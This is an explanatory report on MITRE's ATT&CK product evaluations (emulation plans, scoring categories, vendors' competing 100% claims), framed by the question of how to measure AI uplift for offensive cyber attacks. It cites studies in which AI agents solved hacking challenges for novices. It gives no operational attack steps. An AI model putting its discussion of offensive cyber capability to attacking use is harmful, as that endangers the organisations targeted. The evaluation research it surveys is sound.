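# What vendor adversary-emulation testing teaches about measuring AI offensive cyber uplift

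## What are adversary emulation and AI uplift?

Adversary emulation is a way of testing computer security. Testers copy the actions of a real hacking group, as published by investigators, on a network they control and see whether the defences notice or stop them. AI uplift is the change in an attacker's results that comes from access to an AI model, compared with the same kind of attacker working without it. Since 2018 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has used staged attacks to test commercial security products. The idea of uplift came later, from AI developers and governments that want to know how much a given model would help someone break into computers.

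AI companies have partly committed themselves to measuring uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists some of their promises: OpenAI would track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making biological threats, and Google would track help with "high impact cyber attacks". These commitments require measurement, but the companies' tasks, criteria and reporting differ so much that nobody can compare their results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies and found that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

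### ATT&CK, with a harmless example

ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour, includes tactics, techniques and procedures. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning the attacker's aim at that moment, and a technique as the "how". A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out a technique.

Windows includes a program called ipconfig, which displays a computer's network settings. Support staff run it when a connection fails. An intruder who has just broken into a machine may also run it, to learn where the machine sits on the network. In ATT&CK's terms, the tactic is Discovery, the technique is System Network Configuration Discovery, and running ipconfig is the procedure. MITRE lists 13 known groups that have used the program, including APT29 and Volt Typhoon, which Western governments link to the Russian and Chinese states respectively.

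The action looks the same whether a technician or a spy performs it, so Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, argued that defenders may only need to record each use, and that an alert every time would be excessive. They also pointed out that watching for ipconfig does not cover the whole technique, because a command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, returns the same details. NetSPI, a security-testing company, complains that when a product detects a single procedure in MITRE's product tests, people take this as proof that it covers the technique.

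MITRE released ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for business networks alone. It also has an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE draws mainly on public reports of real incidents, so a new method usually enters ATT&CK after someone has caught an attacker using it. Strom and colleagues warned against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, since nobody can realistically cover every technique.

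### Emulation, EDR, ranges and puzzles

MITRE built ATT&CK for its own experiments. In 2010 its researchers began asking whether they could detect an intruder already inside a network by recording what happened on each computer. Commercial products that do this, called endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, also raise alerts and can block actions. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes the "cyber games" the researchers staged to test their ideas. One team copied the behaviour of known attackers and another tried to detect them, on a section of MITRE's live corporate network with about 250 machines. The researchers chose a live network because a detection method has to distinguish an attack from the noise of ordinary staff activity.

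Adversary emulation differs from red teaming, though many people use the second term for any staged attack. As Strom and colleagues define it, emulation starts from intelligence about a specific adversary and checks the defences at every applicable point in the attack. A red team works without that intelligence and tries to reach its objective undetected, by any route that works. Some emulations are scripted, meaning that the testers fix the steps and their order before the test begins. MITRE's product evaluations are broadly of this kind. Every vendor's software faces the same actions in the same environment, which makes the results comparable.

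Most tests of AI models use other settings, such as capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of data, the flag. Recovering the flag proves success, so scoring doesn't require a judge. Unlike a real intruder, the solver knows that a solution exists. A cyber range is larger. It is a simulated network in which people or AI agents attack or defend. The attacker may have to get through several machines in turn, usually along a planted path, which is a route to the goal that the designers built in. Only some ranges include an active defender, a person or AI system that responds during the attack.

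### Uplift as a number

The simplest definition of uplift is a subtraction:

U = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Here P is a probability, and both probabilities refer to the same stated attacker, task, target and budget. If any of these changes, U can change too. For example, in a trial by RAND, a US research institute, novices gained 18 percentage points from AI on the easiest task and technically trained people gained 5, though most of the trial's estimates were statistically insignificant (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The target matters because attacking an old, unpatched server is different from attacking a well-run bank. The budget covers hours, money and computing. Vaccaro and colleagues insist that the comparison group, which works without AI, keep its search engine, documentation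 and ordinary tools, since a real attacker would have them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting senses of "uplift": a broad one at RAND that covers any gain in human performance, a narrower one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that concerns bad actors, and an occasional one at OpenAI for a model's improvement over its predecessor. The paper also objects that "uplift" presupposes a gain, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". That objection seems fair, but the subtraction that defines U allows a negative result, for example when a model leads its user to spend six hours on approaches that don't work.

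Some researchers divide where the formula above subtracts. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with AI over performance without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same with the probability that an attack succeeds. The choice sounds like bookkeeping, but it can reverse the conclusion. Take three invented attackers:

| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
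|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| Complete beginner | 0% | 2% | 2 points | infinite |

The model helps the novice far more than the professional when uplift is measured as a ratio, but it helps the professional more when uplift is measured as a difference. Per hundred attempts, AI adds 20 successful break-ins for the professional and 4 for the novice. Suppose the world holds 100 such professionals and 10,000 such novices, and each tries once. AI then adds 20 break-ins by professionals and 400 by novices. Estimating harm therefore requires the number of attackers as well as the severity of their attacks, and neither measure includes these. On biological risks, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement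 could matter more in their hands because they have specialist staff, private data and laboratories.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, as in the beginner's row, as a sign that AI has turned someone who could do nothing before into an attacker, and they would give it the highest scrutiny. This is useful as a warning, but the ratio is a poor measurement because a rise from 0% to 2% gets the same score as a rise from 0% to 60%. Chance can also make the ratio infinite. If novices really succeed 1% of the time, a comparison group of 100 will record no successes in more than a third of trials. The same luck shifts the difference in success rates by only one percentage point. However, the ratio has no units, so it allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. The difference is also limited for experts, since someone who already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most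 5 points. Readers can work out either figure if a study reports both success rates.

### What a model can do and what it adds

Uplift is easy to confuse with autonomous capability, which is what an AI agent achieves on its own. Many of the best-known cyber results measure autonomous capability. AISI, for example, estimates a "time horizon", the length of the longest tasks a model can reliably complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. The time horizon uses human experts to gauge how hard a task is, but no one uses the model's help to carry out an attack, so it doesn't measure uplift.

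A model's uplift can be much smaller or larger than its performance alone suggests. One model might solve 70% of a set of tasks alone but raise a specialist's success rate only from 90% to 91%. Another might never finish a task because it loses track of the task halfway through, but explain error messages well enough to raise a novice's success rate from 5% to 25%.

The clearest real cases come from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where some novices had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and others had only the internet. LLMs were already doing well on biology benchmarks, yet the trial's abstract gives completion rates of 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, for 153 participants, a difference well within chance. One explanation the paper offers is that novices cannot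 tell when an answer is wrong and do not know what to ask next. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that LLMs helped novices a lot on written and computer-based tasks. Even there, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full ability. This is a problem of elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and computing budget to get that ability.

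For cyber attacks, results changed quickly. Participants in the RAND trial, using chatbots from 2025, almost never completed the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so this isn't a clean comparison of people with machines. Still, it points to a case where the distinction between a person's uplift and the agent's own ability starts to disappear. If a person can install an agent and hand over the whole task, their uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus their own success rate without it.

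To distinguish these quantities, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study test people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Uplift is the difference in performance between people with the AI and people alone. Comparing people with the AI to the AI alone shows whether the people added anything to the model's output.

### Three questions about any such test

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists experienced in running trials of AI assistance, and grouped the problems these specialists had met under three established kinds of validity.

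A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose a study claims that AI improves "hacking ability" based on results from CTF puzzles. Real intruders also choose targets, stay hidden and recover when something breaks, and the puzzles may require none of these skills. The study has measured puzzle-solving, which may or may not correlate with them.

Internal validity concerns whether the AI or something else produced the difference. Hack The Box, a security-training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day CTF contest. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. Unless the organisers assigned the AI at random, the teams that used it may have differed from the others before the contest began.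 Random assignment deals with that problem but not with some that are specific to AI. People in the comparison group can secretly use a chatbot, and a developer can update the model partway through the study.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, for other attackers, targets and models. It is unusually hard to achieve with AI because the models being tested go out of date so fast. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and by April agents were solving the challenges that had defeated its participants. The absence of active defenders also weakens external validity, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests will now probably need them.

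A strong answer on one count does not make up for a weak one on another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome, which produces a believable answer to the wrong question.

The same three questions apply to MITRE's product evaluations, with the roles of attacker and defender reversed. MITRE holds the attack constant and compares how different defences respond. A test of uplift has to hold the target constant and measure how the attacker's results change with AI. Scripted attacks are repeatable and come with a shared vocabulary, both of which AI evaluators badly want. The question is whether an attack whose steps the testers fixed in advance can validly measure how much AI helps an attacker and, if not, what kind of test could.

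## How does a MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation work?

MITRE calls its product tests ATT&CK Evaluations. The third round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, is convenient to follow from start to finish. MITRE Engenuity (2020), a non-profit foundation that MITRE had recently launched, named the groups in February 2020, and results for 29 vendors came out in April 2021. MITRE has since published much of the material behind the round, and vendors and journalists have described most of the rest.

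### From public reports to a script

MITRE starts by choosing an adversary. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE's intelligence analysts survey the threats that organisations commonly face, pick a group, and analyse its tools and habits so that colleagues can rebuild them as a realistic intrusion. After two rounds of espionage groups, MITRE chose Carbanak and FIN7, which steal money. Frank Duff, who then led the evaluations, said in SC Media's *Vendors are getting better at spotting malicious execution techniques* that they were "heavily documented across industry". MITRE Engenuity (2023) later gave the breadth of public reporting as one reason for choosing Turla, a Russia-based espionage group. A dangerous group is therefore a poor candidate if investigators have published little about it.

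The emulation plan for Carbanak draws on 19 public sources and on contributions MITRE invited from other organisations, according to MITRE's *Carbanak*. In the main scenario, someone at a bank opens a malicious attachment. The attackers gain wider privileges, move to other machines, stay long enough to learn how the bank handles money, and then transfer some to themselves. MITRE arranged the techniques in an order that commonly occurs across Carbanak's operations, so the plan is a composite of many break-ins. Some of it is educated guesswork. Duff told SC Media that little public information existed on how malware runs on Linux, so his team worked from hints that Carbanak had used it and built "a pretty faithful representation of what they could do", which is a looser standard than what they did.

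MITRE divides the attack into steps and each step into substeps, the smallest actions that it scores. The Carbanak and FIN7 round had 20 steps and 174 substeps. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* says that the testers deliberately carry out some techniques by more than one procedure. This partly addresses NetSPI's complaint about products that detect only one procedure for a technique, though many techniques have far more variants than one plan can include.

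### The test days

For the 2020 round, MITRE built two imitation company networks on Microsoft's Azure cloud, one for a bank and one for a hospitality business. Vendors installed their products on them, and MITRE played the attacker. CyCraft, one of the vendors, explains that for the detection tests, vendors had to switch off their products' blocking functions or set them to alert only. Otherwise, a product that stopped the first action would leave nothing further to detect.

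MITRE doesn't try to surprise vendors during these runs. Duff described the first round in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Uses ATT&CK Framework to Evaluate Enterprise Security Products*. MITRE's staff announced each technique as they executed it, and the vendor could ask how they had done it. The vendor then showed what its product had detected, and MITRE verified this. MITRE might also suggest how the product could have caught the action. Finding evidence of an action that has just been announced is much easier than a security analyst's usual task of finding it without being told. A good result therefore means that the evidence was available in the product, but not necessarily that a customer's staff would have found it.

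After the first run, vendors may change their products and ask MITRE to repeat parts of the attack. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, says in *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that in 2024 vendors could add detection rules, collect more data or alter the user interface. CyCraft's *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* describes interface changes in 2020 that revealed data the product had already recorded. Other vendors' products had missed the attack, and those vendors rewrote their detection logic after learning which method the attacker had used.

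The protection test comes last, with blocking switched on. It was new in 2020, and 17 of the 29 vendors chose to take it. In earlier rounds, vendors would tell MITRE that their product would have blocked an action if they had left its protections on, and Duff wanted to be able to check. But if each step of a scripted attack depends on the one before, a product that blocks the first step ends the test, and nobody learns how it would have handled the rest. MITRE therefore wrote a second version of the Carbanak scenario with fewer of these dependencies, so that the testers could execute every step even after a block. CyCraft counts ten protection test cases in that round, five for each group.

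The schedule has varied. Slides by Palo Alto Networks (2024), another vendor, show that the Turla round had two days of detection tests and one day of protection tests. Forrester reports that in 2024 vendors had a day between the detection and protection tests for changes and retests. After testing, MITRE processes the results, takes feedback, and publishes its method and every vendor's results. It also releases the emulation plans, so anyone with a suitable network can repeat the attack.

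### Who runs the attack, and what vendors know

Although the attacks follow a fixed script, MITRE's documents indicate that human operators ran the original ones. They also indicate that the versions for Caldera, MITRE's tool for carrying out attack steps automatically, are mostly adaptations for other people to use. For the second round, which copied the Russian group APT29, MITRE's *APT29 Emulation (ARCHIVED)* (2020) contains one set of resources for running the attack manually and a separate Caldera plug-in. MITRE (2020) offered the automated version as a do-it-yourself test, which Duff thought would suit organisations that can't afford a red team. For Carbanak, MITRE released a machine-readable file with only some of the steps, and warned that it had not tested the plan with Caldera's emulation plug-in.

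The clearest account is MITRE Engenuity's *Tinker Turla Soldier Spy*, which explains that in the later Caldera version of the Turla emulation, a software agent replaces "the red team operator" of the original. The agent issues the operator's commands and also imitates the victim's staff, for example by logging in and opening malicious files. MITRE Engenuity calls the activity almost identical to the original. This was an improvement on earlier Caldera versions, which used Caldera's own agent in place of the imitation malware, because the malware's ways of evading detection matter to the test. MITRE's *Scattered Spider* (2025) materials, from the most recent published round, again include a step-by-step walkthrough for a red team.

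Whether a person or Caldera enters the commands makes little difference for measuring an attacker's ability, because both follow a set plan and neither has to work out what to do next.

Vendors know a good deal about the test in advance. They learned the names Carbanak and FIN7 more than a year before the results came out. The call for participation in the following round, in MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations*, named Wizard Spider and Sandworm and mentioned encrypting a victim's data, a technique for which both groups are notorious. Vendors also receive a document on techniques and scope, though Lex Crumpton, the evaluations' technical lead, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that they do not know which techniques MITRE will choose from it. They can also read the same public reports from which MITRE builds the plan. All this gives them a lot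 of room to tune a product to the test.

### How MITRE scores a substep

MITRE assigns each substep to a category according to how much the product revealed about the action, and gives no overall score. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out the category definitions that applied up to 2022. The right-hand column below shows how they would apply if a tester ran ipconfig, a harmless network-settings program, during an attack.

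| Category | What the product did | Example with ipconfig |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Had no sensor on that kind of machine | The vendor has no software for it |
| None | Had a sensor but no data on the action | No trace |
| Telemetry | Recorded the action without marking it as malicious | A log entry that ipconfig ran |
| General | Marked the action as malicious without explaining why or how | An alert about a suspicious command |
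| Tactic | Also gave the attacker's aim | The alert adds "Discovery" |
| Technique | Gave both the aim and the method | The alert adds "System Network Configuration Discovery" |

The last three categories are analytic detections. MITRE calculated a few summary figures from these labels. Analytic coverage is the number of substeps with an analytic detection, and visibility is the number with at least telemetry. A product that logs everything but never raises an alarm could have perfect visibility and no analytic coverage.

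MITRE can attach two modifiers to a detection. "Configuration change" means that the detection appeared only after the vendor altered its product during the test. "Delayed" means that the detection came late, though vendors define this slightly differently. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) defines a delayed detection as one that needed manual work by a person. Kaspersky, also a vendor, defines it as one that came after the period that counts as real time because it needed additional processing, such as review by a human expert. Delays caused by slow connections or automated data transfers do not count. Neither modifier changes the detection's category, so a technique-level detection that a vendor obtained on the second attempt is still technique-level, and readers or marketing departments may ignore the modifier.

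In the protection test, MITRE records "blocked" or "none" (or "not applicable" where the vendor has no sensor) and the stage the attack had reached. The stage matters because a product gets "blocked" whether it stops the attacker before a password theft or just after it.

### Seven rounds

MITRE (2018) published the first results, for seven vendors, that November. Rolling admission later brought the total to 12. The round copied the methods of APT3, a group that researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and had 136 substeps.

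| Results | Adversaries | Vendors | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2018 | APT3 | 12 | First round, Windows only |
| April 2020 | APT29 | 21 | Tool for viewing vendors' results side by side |
| April 2021 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | Optional protection test, Linux |
| March 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | One detection counted per substep |
| September 2023 | Turla | 30 | Focus on malware with the same privileges as the security product |
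| December 2024 | LockBit and CL0P ransomware, North Korea | 19 | macOS, background noise, false positives, alert volume |
| December 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Cloud, reconnaissance, unmanaged devices |

In the early rounds, MITRE rewarded detections and did not penalise false alarms, so a vendor could do well by turning up its product's sensitivity until it flagged nearly everything. Forrester says that some vendors issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, which would overwhelm a security team in practice.

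MITRE dealt with this in the 2024 round by adding harmless background activity, tracking false positives, and publishing the number and severity of each product's alerts. Palo Alto Networks counts 20 harmless actions in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase that products were supposed to leave alone. Some of the harmless activity used tools that attackers also use, such as AppleScript, which automates tasks on a Mac, so flagging every use of such a tool would produce false positives.

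MITRE also removed the telemetry category that year. According to Palo Alto Networks, MITRE preferred detections that someone can act on, since seeing an action isn't enough to make a detection useful. That is reasonable for most of an attack, but MITRE's own Strom and colleagues advise that simply recording each use of ipconfig may be enough. A product that follows this advice now gets no credit for the record. The change encourages vendors to alert on more actions, while the false-positive checks discourage unnecessary alerts, so vendors now have to decide which of many ambiguous actions deserve an alert, as real security teams do.

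MITRE (2024) also changed the protection test by introducing "micro emulations", short sequences of techniques that attackers often use together. Because each sequence is tested separately, blocking one no longer prevents the rest from being tested, a problem MITRE had handled in 2020 by removing dependencies between steps. But short sequences also give products less context for judging whether an action is malicious. One test consisted of packing up files and sending them out of the network, which employees routinely do for good reasons. Forrester therefore warns against expecting a product to block every sequence, since some actions are suspicious only because of what came before them.

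The 2025 round included what MITRE (2025) calls its first attack on cloud infrastructure, although Palo Alto Networks had already credited the 2024 round with cloud scenarios. The 2025 cloud attack was part of a scenario inspired by Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff and getting around login checks. The other scenario copied Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE also included reconnaissance, the tactic of gathering information about a target before breaking in, which took the form of phishing, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*.

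The same Forrester review describes a larger and more realistic network that included unmanaged devices, which are machines without the vendor's software, such as a contractor's laptop. Many of the products had poor visibility into these devices. An EDR product would struggle with them because it learns about a computer mainly through the software installed on it. Vendors responded to the wider scope by bringing more than EDR. Trend Micro, for example, combined endpoint, network and cloud modules. Because participants no longer submitted the same kind of product, even results from the same round are harder to compare.

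MITRE planned seven protection tests for 2025 and reported six. In one of the six, every action was harmless and the right response was to do nothing, yet products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked something. MITRE dropped the test in which an attacker tampers with the trust relationships of an identity provider, the service that vouches for users when they log in to other systems. According to Forrester, it was too difficult to distinguish the malicious actions from legitimate administration. Administrators routinely set up and edit these relationships, so a product that blocked a change might be blocking legitimate work. MITRE was right to drop the test because it had no clear correct answer to score products against, and I would guess many defenders would agree. But the published results therefore don't cover a method that matters in real intrusions.

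Participation has fallen by almost two thirds since 2023, and SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* names Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne among those that withdrew in 2025. Trifiletti wrote before the 2025 results that MITRE was planning the 2026 round and inviting vendors and practitioners to help shape its goals and metrics. The security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in that year's evaluations. MITRE does not appear to have published results of a 2026 enterprise round by 5 December 2026, but that alone is not a sign of trouble, since it published results of the previous two rounds on 11 and 10 December.

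### What MITRE says the results are for

MITRE mainly wanted to get vendors to improve their products. "We're not Consumer Reports," Duff said in Axios' *Mock Chinese attacks test security tools* (2018), referring to the American magazine that rates household products. He also expected buyers to consult the results and vendors to treat the process partly as marketing, and he seemed relaxed about it. Vendors pay for their evaluations. MITRE calls the exercise "purple teaming", a term for attackers (red) and defenders (blue) working together. This explains features that would be odd in an exam, such as announcing the techniques aloud and allowing retests. If the aim is a better product, a vendor that misses an attack at first but detects it a few days later has succeeded.

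MITRE has said in nearly every round that it does not rank vendors or declare a winner, though several vendors usually claim to have won. Duff also listed factors that buyers should consider but the evaluations leave out, including a product's cost and the skill of the staff who will use it. MITRE's 2020 announcement ruled out scores, ranks and endorsements, but Trifiletti quotes a MITRE vice president, Wen Masters, who likens the evaluations to the certifications that builders earn for meeting high standards. Unlike the evaluations, certifications normally have a pass mark.

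MITRE Engenuity told vendors in *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* that its tests were repeatable and so useful for tracking gradual improvement. This is true when a vendor runs one published plan against successive versions of its own product, but not when results from different rounds are compared, because the adversary changes each time and MITRE has often changed the scoring as well. Shen and colleagues point out that MITRE later replaced first-round categories such as "enrichment" and "specific behavior" without showing how most of them corresponded to the new ones.

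Their figures show how comparing detection counts across rounds can mislead. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, 29 vendors recorded 7,350 detections over 174 substeps, or about 1.5 per vendor for each substep. For the next round, MITRE stopped counting several detections of the same action and kept only the most informative one. In that round, 30 vendors recorded 3,098 detections over 109 substeps, or about 0.95 per vendor for each substep. Because the counting rule changed, this drop of about a third doesn't show that the industry had become worse at detecting attacks.

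## Why can several vendors claim to have won the same evaluation?

MITRE publishes a label for every substep and leaves others to total them. A vendor can choose what to count, whether to include detections from a retest, and what to divide by, and many find a combination that comes to 100%.

The best-documented case comes from the Carbanak and FIN7 round, whose results MITRE published in 2021. CrowdStrike, a US security company, announced "100% detection coverage" because its product had raised an alert in each of the attack's 20 steps. Those steps contained 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues compared the claim with MITRE's data and found that the product had missed 22 substeps. It had recorded the other 152 but raised alerts on only 64 of them, or 37% of all 174.

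CrowdStrike's figure is correct under its own rule, which counted a step if there was at least one alert anywhere in it. Steps in that round averaged almost nine substeps, so a product could score 100% with 20 well-placed alerts and miss the other 154 substeps.

CrowdStrike argued that fewer alerts are better. Its product combines weak signals into a single incident, which the company said cut the number of separate alerts by 90%. A busy security team would rather read one incident than nine alerts. This fairly defends at least some of the 88 silent substeps, since many attacker actions look like ordinary work. It doesn't defend the 22 missed substeps, because a product can't combine signals it never recorded. CrowdStrike also complained that vendors claim a "win" by choosing criteria such as maximum visibility, but it claimed "indisputable leadership" for itself at the end of the same post.

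SentinelOne's *MITRE ATT&CK Framework (Engenuity)* (2021) uses those criteria. SentinelOne had visibility of all 174 substeps and analytic detections for 159, with no delays or configuration changes. On these measures it was far ahead of CrowdStrike. But MITRE did not yet penalise false alarms, so a buyer can't tell from these figures how many would come with that coverage.

### Perfect scores in 2022 and 2023

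The next round, which emulated Wizard Spider and Sandworm, had 19 steps and 109 substeps. SentinelOne (2022) announced 100% prevention, 100% detection and the highest analytic coverage, at 108 of 109 substeps. Cybereason (2022) announced 100% prevention and 100% visibility. Palo Alto Networks' *2022 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations Results* (2022) reports 100% prevention and, when counted by step, 100% detection, although its next line gives analytic coverage of 107 of 109 substeps. CrowdStrike's headline claim was also 100% prevention. It reported visibility on 96% of substeps, but added that it had presented "evidence" for 99%.

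The companies disagreed even on how many protection tests they had passed. Palo Alto Networks counted ten, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason, and Shen and colleagues counted nine. Press coverage did not always help buyers. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) reported that Cybereason had "perfect scores in nearly every aspect", the same words Cybereason had used in its press release a few days earlier.

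In 2023 the vendors' claims directly contradicted each other. In *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* (2023), Palo Alto Networks presented Cortex XDR as the only product with 100% protection and 100% analytic coverage. On the same day, CrowdStrike (2023) announced 100% protection, 100% visibility and 100% analytic detection. Cybereason (2023) accused other vendors of cherry-picking and then listed its own 100% scores for protection, detection and visibility.

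Palo Alto Networks said that its rivals had only detected something in every major step. That was how CrowdStrike reached 100% in 2021, but it doesn't fit the 2023 claims. CrowdStrike claimed analytic detections for all 143 substeps, and Cybereason claimed visibility of all 143. The trade publication eSecurity Planet (2023) calculated its own tables from the results and also put five vendors at 100% visibility by substep.

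Configuration changes explain the contradiction better. Palo Alto Networks made none, and by its count every other vendor missed at least one substep without the detections that depended on such changes. CrowdStrike mentioned "minimum configuration changes" near the end of its post. By default, MITRE's results website included detections that depended on configuration changes. Buyers would therefore see several perfect products, but only one if they filtered those detections out.

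Palo Alto Networks wrote that it had blocked all 129 substeps of the protection tests. If a product blocked one substep, MITRE also gave it credit for the later ones in that test, which could no longer run. eSecurity Planet found that Palo Alto Networks had stopped all 13 tests at the first step, so it apparently blocked 13 substeps and got credit for 116 that never ran. Stopping an attack at the first step is the best possible outcome for a customer, but it doesn't show that the product could have blocked the other 116 substeps.

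Even a publication with no product to sell has to choose a denominator, and that choice can change its ranking. eSecurity Planet divided each vendor's detections by 143 substeps, or by 132 if the vendor had skipped the Linux tests. Deep Instinct came ninth with 89.4% and Malwarebytes fourteenth with 82.5%. Both percentages correspond to 118 detected substeps, so Deep Instinct ranked five places higher only because its detections were divided by 132 instead of 143.

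Cynet, itself a competitor, defends this method in *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. It argues that a substep that doesn't apply to a product should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. That makes sense for a buyer with only Windows machines, but if a buyer has Linux servers, a product that can't run on them leaves the same gap as one that runs but detects nothing.

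Vendors toned down their language in 2025. SecurityWeek noticed that they avoided declaring outright victory, though several still advertised 100% in particular categories. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection in a chart that covers results "after all execution runs were completed". Cybereason claimed 90 out of 90 without configuration changes, and no false positives. Yet Forrester lists Cybereason among the three vendors that blocked harmless activity in that round's false-positive test. Cybereason may have meant its false-positive claim to cover only the detection tests.

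### Four measures from the same labels

Shen and colleagues tried to replace this improvisation with four fixed measures. Two are ratios calculated from MITRE's own counts, and the other two, confidence and quality, are new.

- Visibility = visible substeps ÷ all substeps
- Analytic coverage = substeps with an analytic detection ÷ visible substeps
- Confidence = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) ÷ (4 × visible substeps)
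- Quality = visible substeps without a modifier ÷ visible substeps

In the confidence formula, "technique", "tactic" and so on stand for the number of substeps with that label. Confidence measures how fully the product explained what it detected. It is 25% if every detection is telemetry and 100% if every detection names the technique. The modifiers in the quality formula are "delayed" and "configuration change".

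A hypothetical product goes through an evaluation with 10 steps and 100 substeps. It picks up 90 of the substeps: 30 as telemetry, 10 as general detections, 10 with the tactic identified and 40 with the technique identified. It picks up 18 of the 90 only after the vendor changes its configuration. None of its detections is late, and it raises at least one alert in every step.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
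|---|---|---|
| Steps with a detection | 10 ÷ 10 | 100% |
| Visibility | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Quality | 72 ÷ 90 | 80% |
| Visibility before configuration changes | 72 ÷ 100 | 72% |
| Analytic coverage | 60 ÷ 90 | 67% |
| Confidence | (160 + 30 + 20 + 30) ÷ 360 | 67% |

The vendor can advertise 100% and a competitor can reply with 67%, and both will have done their sums correctly. There is a lower figure still. Shen and colleagues divide analytic detections by the substeps a product saw, whereas vendors usually divide by all substeps, which here gives 60%. For CrowdStrike's 64 detections in 2021, the two methods give 42% and 37%. (Elsewhere Shen and colleagues put CrowdStrike's analytic coverage at 46.2%, which neither method produces.)

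Dividing by visible substeps also rewards a product for seeing less. A product that saw only 40 of the 100 substeps, but named the technique each time without delays or changes, would have 40% visibility and perfect scores on the other three measures. A milder version happened in the Carbanak and FIN7 round. According to Shen and colleagues, FireEye had slightly below-average visibility, at 78.2%, but its analytic coverage was 90.3%, far above the average of 69.8%. CrowdStrike was above average on visibility but well below average on analytic coverage. Reports that quote one of these measures should therefore also quote the other.

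The weights in the confidence formula are arbitrary. Shen and colleagues say that they chose the numbers 1 to 4 "intuitively" and that others could adjust them. The choice can decide which product wins. Suppose a second product also detects 90 substeps but gives only a general alert for each. Its confidence is 50%, against 67% for the first product. If the weight of a general alert rises from 2 to 3 and the other weights stay the same, the second product scores 75% and the first 69%. Setting the weights properly would require measuring how much time an explanation saves a security analyst, which probably differs between teams.

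The quality measure has a less obvious weighting, which treats a delay and a configuration change as equally bad. Shen and colleagues justify this by saying that both involve manual adjustment or analysis. But a delayed detection would still reach a customer, though perhaps too late to be much use, while one that depended on a configuration change might never have reached them. All four measures also count every substep equally, so missing the theft of an administrator's password lowers a product's score by the same amount as missing the attacker looking at a folder.

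### Should MITRE rank the products?

MITRE could settle some of these disputes by giving up its policy of not ranking vendors.

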